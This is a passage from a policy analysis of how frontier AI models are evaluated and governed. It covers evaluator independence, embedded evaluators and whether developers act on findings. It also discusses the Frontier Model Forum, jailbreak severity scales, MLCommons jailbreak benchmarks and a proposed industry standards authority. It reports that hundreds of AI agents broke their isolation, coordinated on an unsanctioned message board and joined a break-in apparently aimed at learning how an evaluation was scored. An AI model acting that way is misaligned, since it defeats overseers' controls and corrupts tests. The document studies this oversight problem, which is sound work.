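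Ownership raises a similar problem. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar one of that company's competitors from doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its outside assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

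Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A charity, rather than the developer, might fund an evaluator while the charity's main donor owns shares that would lose value after a bad report. This can matter even if the donor never interferes, because evaluators may know who funds them and what that person owns. Requiring evaluators to disclose their major donors' holdings in the company under test would solve much of this problem, although some donors might refuse and give their money elsewhere.

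His objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation may soften a report to secure the next invitation, and no disclosure form can reveal that. METR illustrates this dependence. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says these companies have provided access and tokens, which it uses in its evaluations and research. That doesn't show METR has softened anything, but it would lose something valuable if the companies stopped providing them.

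In a comment on *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter defended the movement of staff between companies and evaluators, because expertise is rare and financial regulators face the same problem. The commenter thought evaluators' fear of losing access was a much better criticism. That seems right, because excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier developer would leave few people able to run these tests. Disclosure lets readers take a person's past employment into account, but they can't do the same for a finding that an evaluator decided not to pursue.

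### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for embedding outside evaluators in their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter that set out five conditions for doing this credibly.

- **Independence.** Besides being free of ownership by developers and of payment tied to results, evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. They should keep full editorial control.
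- **Several viewpoints.** A company should embed more than one organisation and encourage them to publish where their conclusions differ, from each other's and from those of the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. The company may request redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
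- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they reach unflattering conclusions.
- **Employee-level access.** Evaluators should see the same systems, data and physical spaces as the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and speak to relevant employees privately.

Some of these conditions address weaknesses in AEF-1. Secure funding would make an evaluator less worried about offending a developer, and embedding several evaluators makes it harder for the developer to choose only the one with the lowest scores. But the letter's protections against retaliation don't expressly include a promise to invite a critical evaluator back. A fixed term of several years, which the company couldn't end early because of a bad report, would fill that gap.

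The argument for embedding evaluators rests partly on timing. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, points out that outside tests of the finished model could not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses it. Apollo was moving towards embedded work and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless.

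METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, shows what outsiders can learn with deeper access. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

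Testing the released model could not have established any of this. Someone who knew only about the break-in might have suspected one faulty agent, a problem that a better-behaved model could have solved. Evidence that hundreds of agents coordinated also suggests a problem with the isolation between them, which questioning a single model would not test. METR's conclusion about motive is less certain than its finding that the agents communicated, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acted.

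Deeper access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, while the open letter would allow redactions only on narrower grounds. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

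METR was able to disclose that these redactions existed and list the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It is useful for readers to know that a well-informed outsider had doubts, but they can't tell how strong the evidence for those doubts was. A second evaluator with the same access could check, so the open letter's call for several evaluators would help.

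Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to ensure useful results now that key companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. An evaluator can have a staff pass, read thousands of internal documents and still not know whether a model is dangerous. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to put it together. Access is more likely to produce evidence if the evaluator decides beforehand what to look for and what result would count against the company. An embedded evaluator could, for instance, plant 50 simulated attacks among an agent's ordinary activity and count how many the company's monitoring catches. That count could embarrass the company, and the evaluator could not get it by reading the monitoring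 policy.

Early practice also falls short of the promises. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, as Anthropic had. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI called them a first phase, so the access may grow. If companies use "embedded" for different levels of access, readers will need the terms of each agreement to know how much access the evaluators have.

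### Whether companies act on the results

Even an independent evaluation with excellent access reduces risk only if someone acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues studied how often that happens. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

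The researchers then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

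They found no such response to 154 of the 179 (86%). Casper and colleagues documented that governments made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because unannounced or uncredited fixes count as no response. A developer might fix a flaw quietly because an announcement would help attackers, or change a model after several reports without crediting any of them. The researchers also had to judge whether a response was proportionate, and others might judge differently. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the remaining 77 would be 43% of the significant risks. And if companies did fix most of these problems, outsiders have no way to confirm it.

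AEF-1 governs the evaluator's work, and the open letter adds duties for the company to grant access and tolerate criticism, but neither set of independence rules requires a developer to act on a finding. Casper and colleagues compared evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

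A standard could start by requiring the developer to reply publicly to every serious finding within, say, 60 days. The developer would state whether it had fixed the problem, disputed the finding or accepted the risk, and why. If the details would help an attacker, the original evaluator could retest the model and publish only whether the fix worked.

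## How the Frontier Model Forum turns members' practice into shared guidance

A rule requiring developers to respond to serious findings would need a body to draft it and persuade competing companies to accept it. The Frontier Model Forum already does something similar for testing methods. It gets developers to compare how they test models and publishes what they agree on, but it can't make them follow it.

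Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its founding announcement, *Our purpose*, describes it as "one vehicle" for work on AI safety across organisations. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. By its own account, then, the Forum supports standards but does not issue or enforce them.

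### Members, money and control

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it does not lobby, its members' fees fund its work, and a board of members' representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. It does give governments its views, and its *Publications* lists testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026 and five responses to US government consultations.

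Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders in May 2024, and the Forum had announced no other new members by July 2026. All six members are American, and "industry consensus" in a Forum document usually means agreement among these six companies. The Forum defines "frontier" more broadly than the current state of the art so that more organisations can contribute. Even so, when it counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in April 2025, half of them were not members, including xAI, Nvidia and Cohere.

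To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. None of these criteria requires a member to follow the Forum's guidance.

Each member company has one seat on the board. Most board members, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy, work in policy or public affairs, so the technical content has to come from other staff. The founders also promised an Advisory Board with diverse backgrounds, but the annual report names only the six company representatives.

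The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Between 55% and 61% of its spending went to programmes. These funds are enough to convene experts and write reports, but not to test every new frontier model. The annual report describes four workstreams, on biology, cyber attacks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. By June 2026 the Forum's *Updates* page listed a fifth, on nuclear risks.

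### From a workshop to a technical report

*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, was the first in the Frontier Model Forum's series of briefs on testing. The Forum interviewed safety experts from its member companies and held workshops with them to find practices that apply whatever the risk. The Forum promised to include comments from outside researchers "where possible", so they were not a requirement for publication. NIST, by contrast, publishes its drafts and invites anyone to comment before finalizing them.

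The brief's six recommendations to developers include consulting experts, varying prompts, testing the finished product and considering "marginal" risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do. The Forum allowed exceptions to this last recommendation. For harmful bias, whether a system is biased at all may matter more than whether it is worse than the alternatives.

It also advised developers to test ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks, since each can reveal risks that the other misses. Finally, it advised them to publish some test questions and keep the rest private.

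None of this was precise enough to check because, as the Forum explained, the science of measuring AI safety was still immature and researchers had little consensus to draw on. Later documents filled in some of the detail. For biology, the Forum held bi-monthly meetings with experts from inside and outside its member companies, which informed a March 2025 brief. The brief sorts information about biological tests into three tiers: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept inside the company.

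In April 2025 the Forum began a series of longer technical reports. It said that companies' frameworks now shared a structure but still differed significantly in practice, and that consistent methods would let outsiders compare developers' claims about their models. The table traces the July 2024 advice through the later briefs and reports.

| Advice in July 2024 | Later document | What it added |
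| --- | --- | --- |
| Consult subject experts | Cyber report, February 2026 | How to work out which steps of an attack to test |
| Test the product as well as the model | Taxonomy of evaluations, December 2024 | Separate tests for safeguards and for maximal capability |
| Consider marginal risk | Thresholds report, June 2025 | Which baselines members used |
| Vary the prompts | Capability assessments report, April 2025 | Repeated runs, and checks that tell refusal from inability |
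| Test ordinary use and attacks | Mitigations report, June 2025 | How to assess safeguards |
| Publish part of the test | Reporting tiers, March 2025 | Three audiences for biological results |

The Forum's advice on marginal risk became more detailed but did not become a rule. In 2024 the Forum told developers to think about the baseline they compared a model with. A year later it could report which baselines its members had chosen, which an outsider would have struggled to find out. But the Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) left the choice of baseline as "an open question" that might benefit from common practice across the industry.

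The Forum's method makes this likely. It looks for what its members have in common, so where they differ it can either describe the difference or choose wording loose enough to cover everyone. If five members repeat each test at least ten times and the sixth repeats it three times, the Forum can write that members repeat their tests, but it can't describe "at least ten times" as a shared practice until the sixth company does the same.

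The process is also slow for a field in which a test can become outdated within a year. Almost nine months passed between the July 2024 brief and the first technical report. The Forum had published 18 briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, but none between early August 2025 and late January 2026. The 2026 briefs cover newer problems, such as the security of AI agents, testing in several languages for weapons and hacking risks, and whether a model's written reasoning reliably shows what it is doing.

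### Sharing warnings between competitors

Reports can take months to write, which is too slow for alerting a company to a weakness that a rival has just found. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange such information privately. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. Threats include people trying to steal or manipulate a model, and the methods they use. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development or hacking.

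The third category could make companies' tests more similar. Suppose one developer finds that a new software tool makes its model much better at fixing failed laboratory procedures. If it tells the other five, they can add the tool to their tests before their next release. A company outside the Forum would learn of it only if someone published the finding.

The Forum's mandate also covers sharing with government and civil society, but only its member companies are parties to the agreement. The Forum says it wants to refine the arrangement to support wider collaboration. Outsiders have little basis for judging how well it works, because there is no public record of private warnings that prevent incidents or of warnings that companies fail to send.

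### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

A company that receives a warning about a jailbreak has to decide how urgently to respond. Some jailbreaks only make a model rude, while others get it to write working attack software. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, modelled on one that security teams already use for software flaws.

That older scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, how difficult the attack is, and whether it needs a password or a victim who clicks on something. Other questions cover how badly the attack could damage the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. A published formula turns the answers into the score.

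Under version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw scores 9.8, or "critical", if anyone can easily exploit it over the internet, without a password or a victim's help, and do the maximum damage to the affected system. An otherwise identical flaw scores 6.8, or "medium", if the attacker has to touch the machine. Two people who answer the scoring questions the same way always get the same score, so any dispute has to be about a particular answer.

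Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes the Forum's proposal to grade jailbreaks by capability gains, scope, and ease of deployment. A jailbreak that unlocks expert help is less dangerous if it works on only one narrow task or takes rare skill to use.

An earlier draft from Anthropic shows one way to combine such factors into a rating, though it is a separate proposal limited to hacking, and the Forum's scale need not use the same rules. Anthropic published the draft in early July 2026, just after redeploying its Fable 5 model (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The model had been offline during a brief suspension, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* attributes to export controls. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded from the incident that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate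 jailbreaks, and was working on a shared rubric with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all Forum members.

Anthropic grades a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). In the table's example, a researcher finds a technique that gets expert-level help from a model, but only with a single software flaw, and reports it in confidence. Someone later posts the same technique online.

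| Axis | What it measures | Reported in confidence | Posted online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | How many targets or tasks it works on | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Depends on the technique | Unchanged |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | 0 | Maximum |

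The total rises by the full discoverability score, although neither the model nor the technique has changed. Capability gain would be lower if most of the model's answers were wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones. If capability gain were zero, the scoring would stop there and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to find.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so it makes some sense to add the scores. If each extra point made a jailbreak three times as dangerous, two extra points would make it nine times as dangerous. But adding scores can put very different jailbreaks at the same level. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first might reveal a devastating flaw in widely used software, while the second gives a little help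 with several minor tasks.

Anthropic lets reviewers raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because one output is exceptionally dangerous, no fix will be available soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. This rule prevents a company from calculating a high rating and then lowering it, but the company can still score the axes leniently.

A jailbreak rating also goes out of date faster than a CVSS base score, because capability gain depends on what else attackers can use, as in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. So a rating needs a date, the model's exact version and a list of the tools used for comparison. Without these details, two companies could give the same technique different ratings that are both correct.

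Researchers who report jailbreaks probably have the most to gain from a common scale. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, so even well-connected testers face these problems. With a published scale, researchers and companies could argue about whether a technique works on one task or twenty. Governments could use the same ratings to decide which reports need their attention, and Forum members could use them to sort the warnings they send each other.

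A company can't decide what to do from a rating alone. Security teams have found this with CVSS, which measures how bad a flaw is but not how likely attackers are to use it. Resilient Cyber draws lessons from two later tools: EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which guides users to a decision through a series of questions. A jailbreak scale would similarly be more useful if companies agreed on what to do at each level, such as telling other members within a day or fixing the problem within a week.

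### Paying for new tests

The Forum also helps to pay for tests through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that the four founding members and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. One of its aims is to make independent, standardised evaluations possible. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. A second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. (Meserole's letter in the annual report puts the total above $10 million, but the two rounds come to about $9.2 million.)

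Its best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed. The test has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research, some with original photographs and microscope images, and a textbook would not answer many of them. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions, so they can all run the same problems, which a Forum brief does not provide. A score around 50% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points if the questions were unrelated, so the test can separate models that differ widely but not ones that are close.

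Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and organized them by the steps of an attack, much like the Forum's biology taxonomy. The Forum's annual report lists the dataset as forthcoming, pending a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

The Forum took over the fund from an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Companies whose models will face these tests now oversee the body that chooses which tests to fund. A grant to write questions is less worrying than payment for a favourable result, because anyone with access to the questions can check them. But the Forum could still neglect a kind of test that its members would rather not face. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent problems.

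### MLCommons and a test that produces grades

MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, takes a different approach to jailbreaks. Its AILuminate benchmark gives a model risky requests, first plainly and then with jailbreaks, and compares the results. In version 0.5, MLCommons found that 35 of 39 text models got lower grades under attack, and safety scores fell by an average of 19.81%. It also used 400 prompts to test five models that handle images as well as text, and their scores fell by 25.27%.

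An AI model grades each answer as violating or not, with a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. Suppose these are the shares of bad answers it passes and of harmless answers it rejects. If a model really gives bad answers 10% of the time, the grader would report about 35%. If jailbreaks raise the true rate to 30%, it would report about 46%. The true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 11, so these errors would understate the jailbreaks' effect. That holds only if the grader is equally accurate on answers given with and without jailbreaks, and jailbroken answers may be harder to judge.

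The published error rates let outsiders do this sort of calculation, which no Forum brief allows. However, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results do not name the models. Three earned "Very Good", meaning somewhat better than a reference system, and none earned "Excellent", but customers can't tell which three. MLCommons also runs open working groups, and its plans for the benchmark invited researchers and developers to contribute new jailbreak techniques and engineering work (MLCommons, 2026), whereas the Forum draws mainly on its members.

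MLCommons measures how often safeguards fail, while the Forum's severity scale would grade how much a particular failure matters. MLCommons uses binary marking, so a mildly harmful answer counts as much as a catastrophic one. A model that fails rarely but disastrously could score well on the first measure and terribly on the second, so a standard for testing safeguards should probably require both.

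### How much the Forum has achieved

The Forum's main advantage is that its staff can ask people at six competing developers how they choose baselines or decide that a test has failed, and then publish a comparison. Few outsiders could do that. The Forum's documents have also become more specific since 2024. If companies adopt the severity scale, it would be a step from advice towards a specification.

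The Frontier Model Forum's influence on what companies do is harder to establish. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published a framework that names advanced cyber attacks as a key risk. But at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and half of the first 12 to appear came from companies outside the Forum. Members might well have written theirs without the Forum.

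Outside reviewers still find weaknesses in areas that the Forum's guidance covers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Four of those five companies belong to the Forum. The institute also praised one member, Anthropic, for strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research.

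The Forum does not publish which members follow its advice, so readers have to compare its reports with each company's system cards. It could ask each member to state once a year which recommended practices it follows and why it departs from the others. The Forum would not have to grade anyone, but the companies on its board would have to accept the embarrassment of disclosing their departures publicly.

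It would be harder for the Forum to grade its members itself. Meserole answers to a board made up of the companies he would be grading, and their fees pay for the work. Company staff might also be less frank in workshops if the Forum could use their answers against their employer, and frank answers make its reports useful. These are good reasons to let the Forum keep writing guidance and have someone else check compliance.

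## The proposed industry standards authority

In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described plans for a body that might do some of this checking. The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a firm or shut it out of the market only because federal law gives it that power, and no law would give SAFA similar power.

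### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm buys and sells shares and other securities for its customers. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every US brokerage firm to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, and to join a registered association of brokers. FINRA is the only such association for general brokerage firms, so in practice they must join it.

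FINRA writes rules on matters such as how firms advertise and how they supervise their staff. The Act requires it to submit rule changes to the SEC, which must approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and question their employees. The Act requires FINRA to enforce the securities laws and its own rules, and to discipline members through penalties such as fines, suspension and expulsion. The detailed duty to hand over records comes from a FINRA rule that the SEC approved. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

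Suppose examiners find that a firm has been hiding losses from its customers, and FINRA fines it $500,000. The firm can appeal, but it can't escape the fine by resigning, because it would then lose the right to do most of its business. If membership were voluntary, a firm facing a large enough fine could leave.

The SEC's supervision also helps make these powers lawful. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without that review. A law that gave SAFA similar powers would probably need to have a federal agency supervise it.

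Congress first provided for associations of this kind in 1938 but didn't make membership compulsory until 1983. Before then, firms could stay out of FINRA's predecessor, but this was expensive because the law let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another. A self-regulator can therefore start with voluntary members if they get something valuable that outsiders don't.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a private plan

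The proposal to apply this idea to AI followed a messy month for the US government and AI developers. In June 2026, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

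On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on FINRA, with federal oversight and funding mostly from industry. It would write test protocols and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above certain thresholds on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. All other models would be exempt.

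Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved effective, a model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the US. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would at first develop them in consultation with developers, and later write its own and keep them hidden. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

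"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum for how long before release a developer has to share a model, but no minimum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would still comply. Even with the full 30 days, testers could rerun an existing hacking test such as Zero Energy many times, but they probably couldn't build a new one or complete a large trial with volunteers. A binding version would need a minimum period, with more time for models near a threshold.

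Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent, whereas the written proposal said only that the board should include independent experts. Rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the proposal, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already called for a government agency that could block unsafe models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

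The White House was already considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulator, but it is an odd supervisor for this work because judging whether a biology test is sound takes different expertise.

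By August, officials had circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, which cited two people who had seen a draft. In early September, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) described two models still under consideration, neither run by government. Two weeks later, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

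Accounts of why the order stalled differ. It stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider, describes a milder objection. In an August phone call, Zuckerberg argued to President Trump that the people appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask him to scrap the plan.

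Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and both could be true. Huang's public remarks in September are weaker evidence that he opposed a standards body, because they were about predictions that AI could destroy humanity, which he called "irresponsible" and said had no basis in science. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg later drafted the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September, so he was willing to accept some common commitments.

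The three developers then went ahead without the government. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that they had been discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal.

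OpenAI has confirmed only the collaboration and where the idea came from. Unnamed people told The Information about the name SAFA, its functions, the candidates to lead it, and the plan to operate without government oversight. They expected it to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, the companies had not announced a launch, charter or appointment.

### What SAFA would do

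SAFA would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for independent auditors. 李 reports that it would also turn developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. For example, a promise to "test for biological risks before release" could become a rule that sets the test conditions and what the company must report.

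Developers disclosed the hacking incidents of July 2026 in their own formats and on their own timetables. A common rule from the authority could set a deadline and list the facts to include. Standards for auditor qualifications could also fill gaps in AEF-1, which has no question about recent employment, for example.

In September, the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work for the US government, but some members doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add further tests. Nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

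The group also hadn't settled who would have to join. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The group didn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but they could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that no one had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

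The table compares the reported plan with FINRA and with the Frontier Model Forum, which can't enforce its guidance.

| Power | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compel firms to join | Yes, by statute | No | Undecided, and no law requires it |
| Write binding rules | Yes, by statute; the SEC must approve most of them | No, it publishes guidance | Would write standards; how binding they would be is unclear |
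| Inspect members | Yes, under its own rules, which the SEC approves | No | Would support outside testing; its own role is undecided |
| Fine or expel | Yes, by statute | No power to fine | Not set out |
| Certify outside auditors | No | No | Would set qualifications |
| Answer to a federal agency | Yes, by statute | No | No |

Without a statute, SAFA would have to rely on contracts. Members could agree in advance to pay penalties or to let SAFA publish any failure to meet its standards. But a company could resign if membership became too burdensome, perhaps just as it was about to release a dangerous model. Leaving would be harder if large customers, insurers or government buyers required a SAFA certificate, just as discounts once gave brokers a reason to stay in FINRA's predecessor. SAFA could also require a year's notice before a company left and keep the right to publish findings about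 models it had already examined.

The people reportedly under discussion for the senior posts would bring experience and some conflicts of interest. They included Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. 李 noted that the working group had not yet contacted some of the people on its list.

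Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. METR would probably want SAFA's accreditation as an auditor, and OpenAI would be subject to SAFA's standards. Each adviser would have to give up the conflicting role or stay out of many of SAFA's decisions.

### Expertise, speed and who pays

Supporters of self-regulation argue that most people who know how to test frontier models work for developers, and that a private body could pay enough to hire some of them. It could also change its tests quickly. Hassabis wanted new tests every quarter, but a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them, which can take more than a year. SAFA might be faster than FINRA, because it wouldn't need the SEC's approval. But without that requirement, nobody could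 overrule SAFA if its members made the tests too easy for themselves.

Regulatory capture is the risk that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers have gone back on safety commitments over the past year, and that government must therefore have final authority to set and enforce standards. On this view, companies can advise on a standard, but government decides what it requires and what happens to companies that break it.

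Supporters of private standards reply that government control has its own dangers. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The June export-control order gives this argument some force, since Anthropic had no published standard it could use to contest the order. But the argument supports a body independent of both the White House and the developers, and SAFA as reported would be independent only of the White House.

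Government could also supervise several private regulators instead of one. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses "regulatory markets", in which government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each company has to choose a regulator. Competition gives the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests, but it could also give them a reason to be lenient. Government would therefore have to check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed. Checking the results would take much of the technical skill that self-regulation was supposed to supply.

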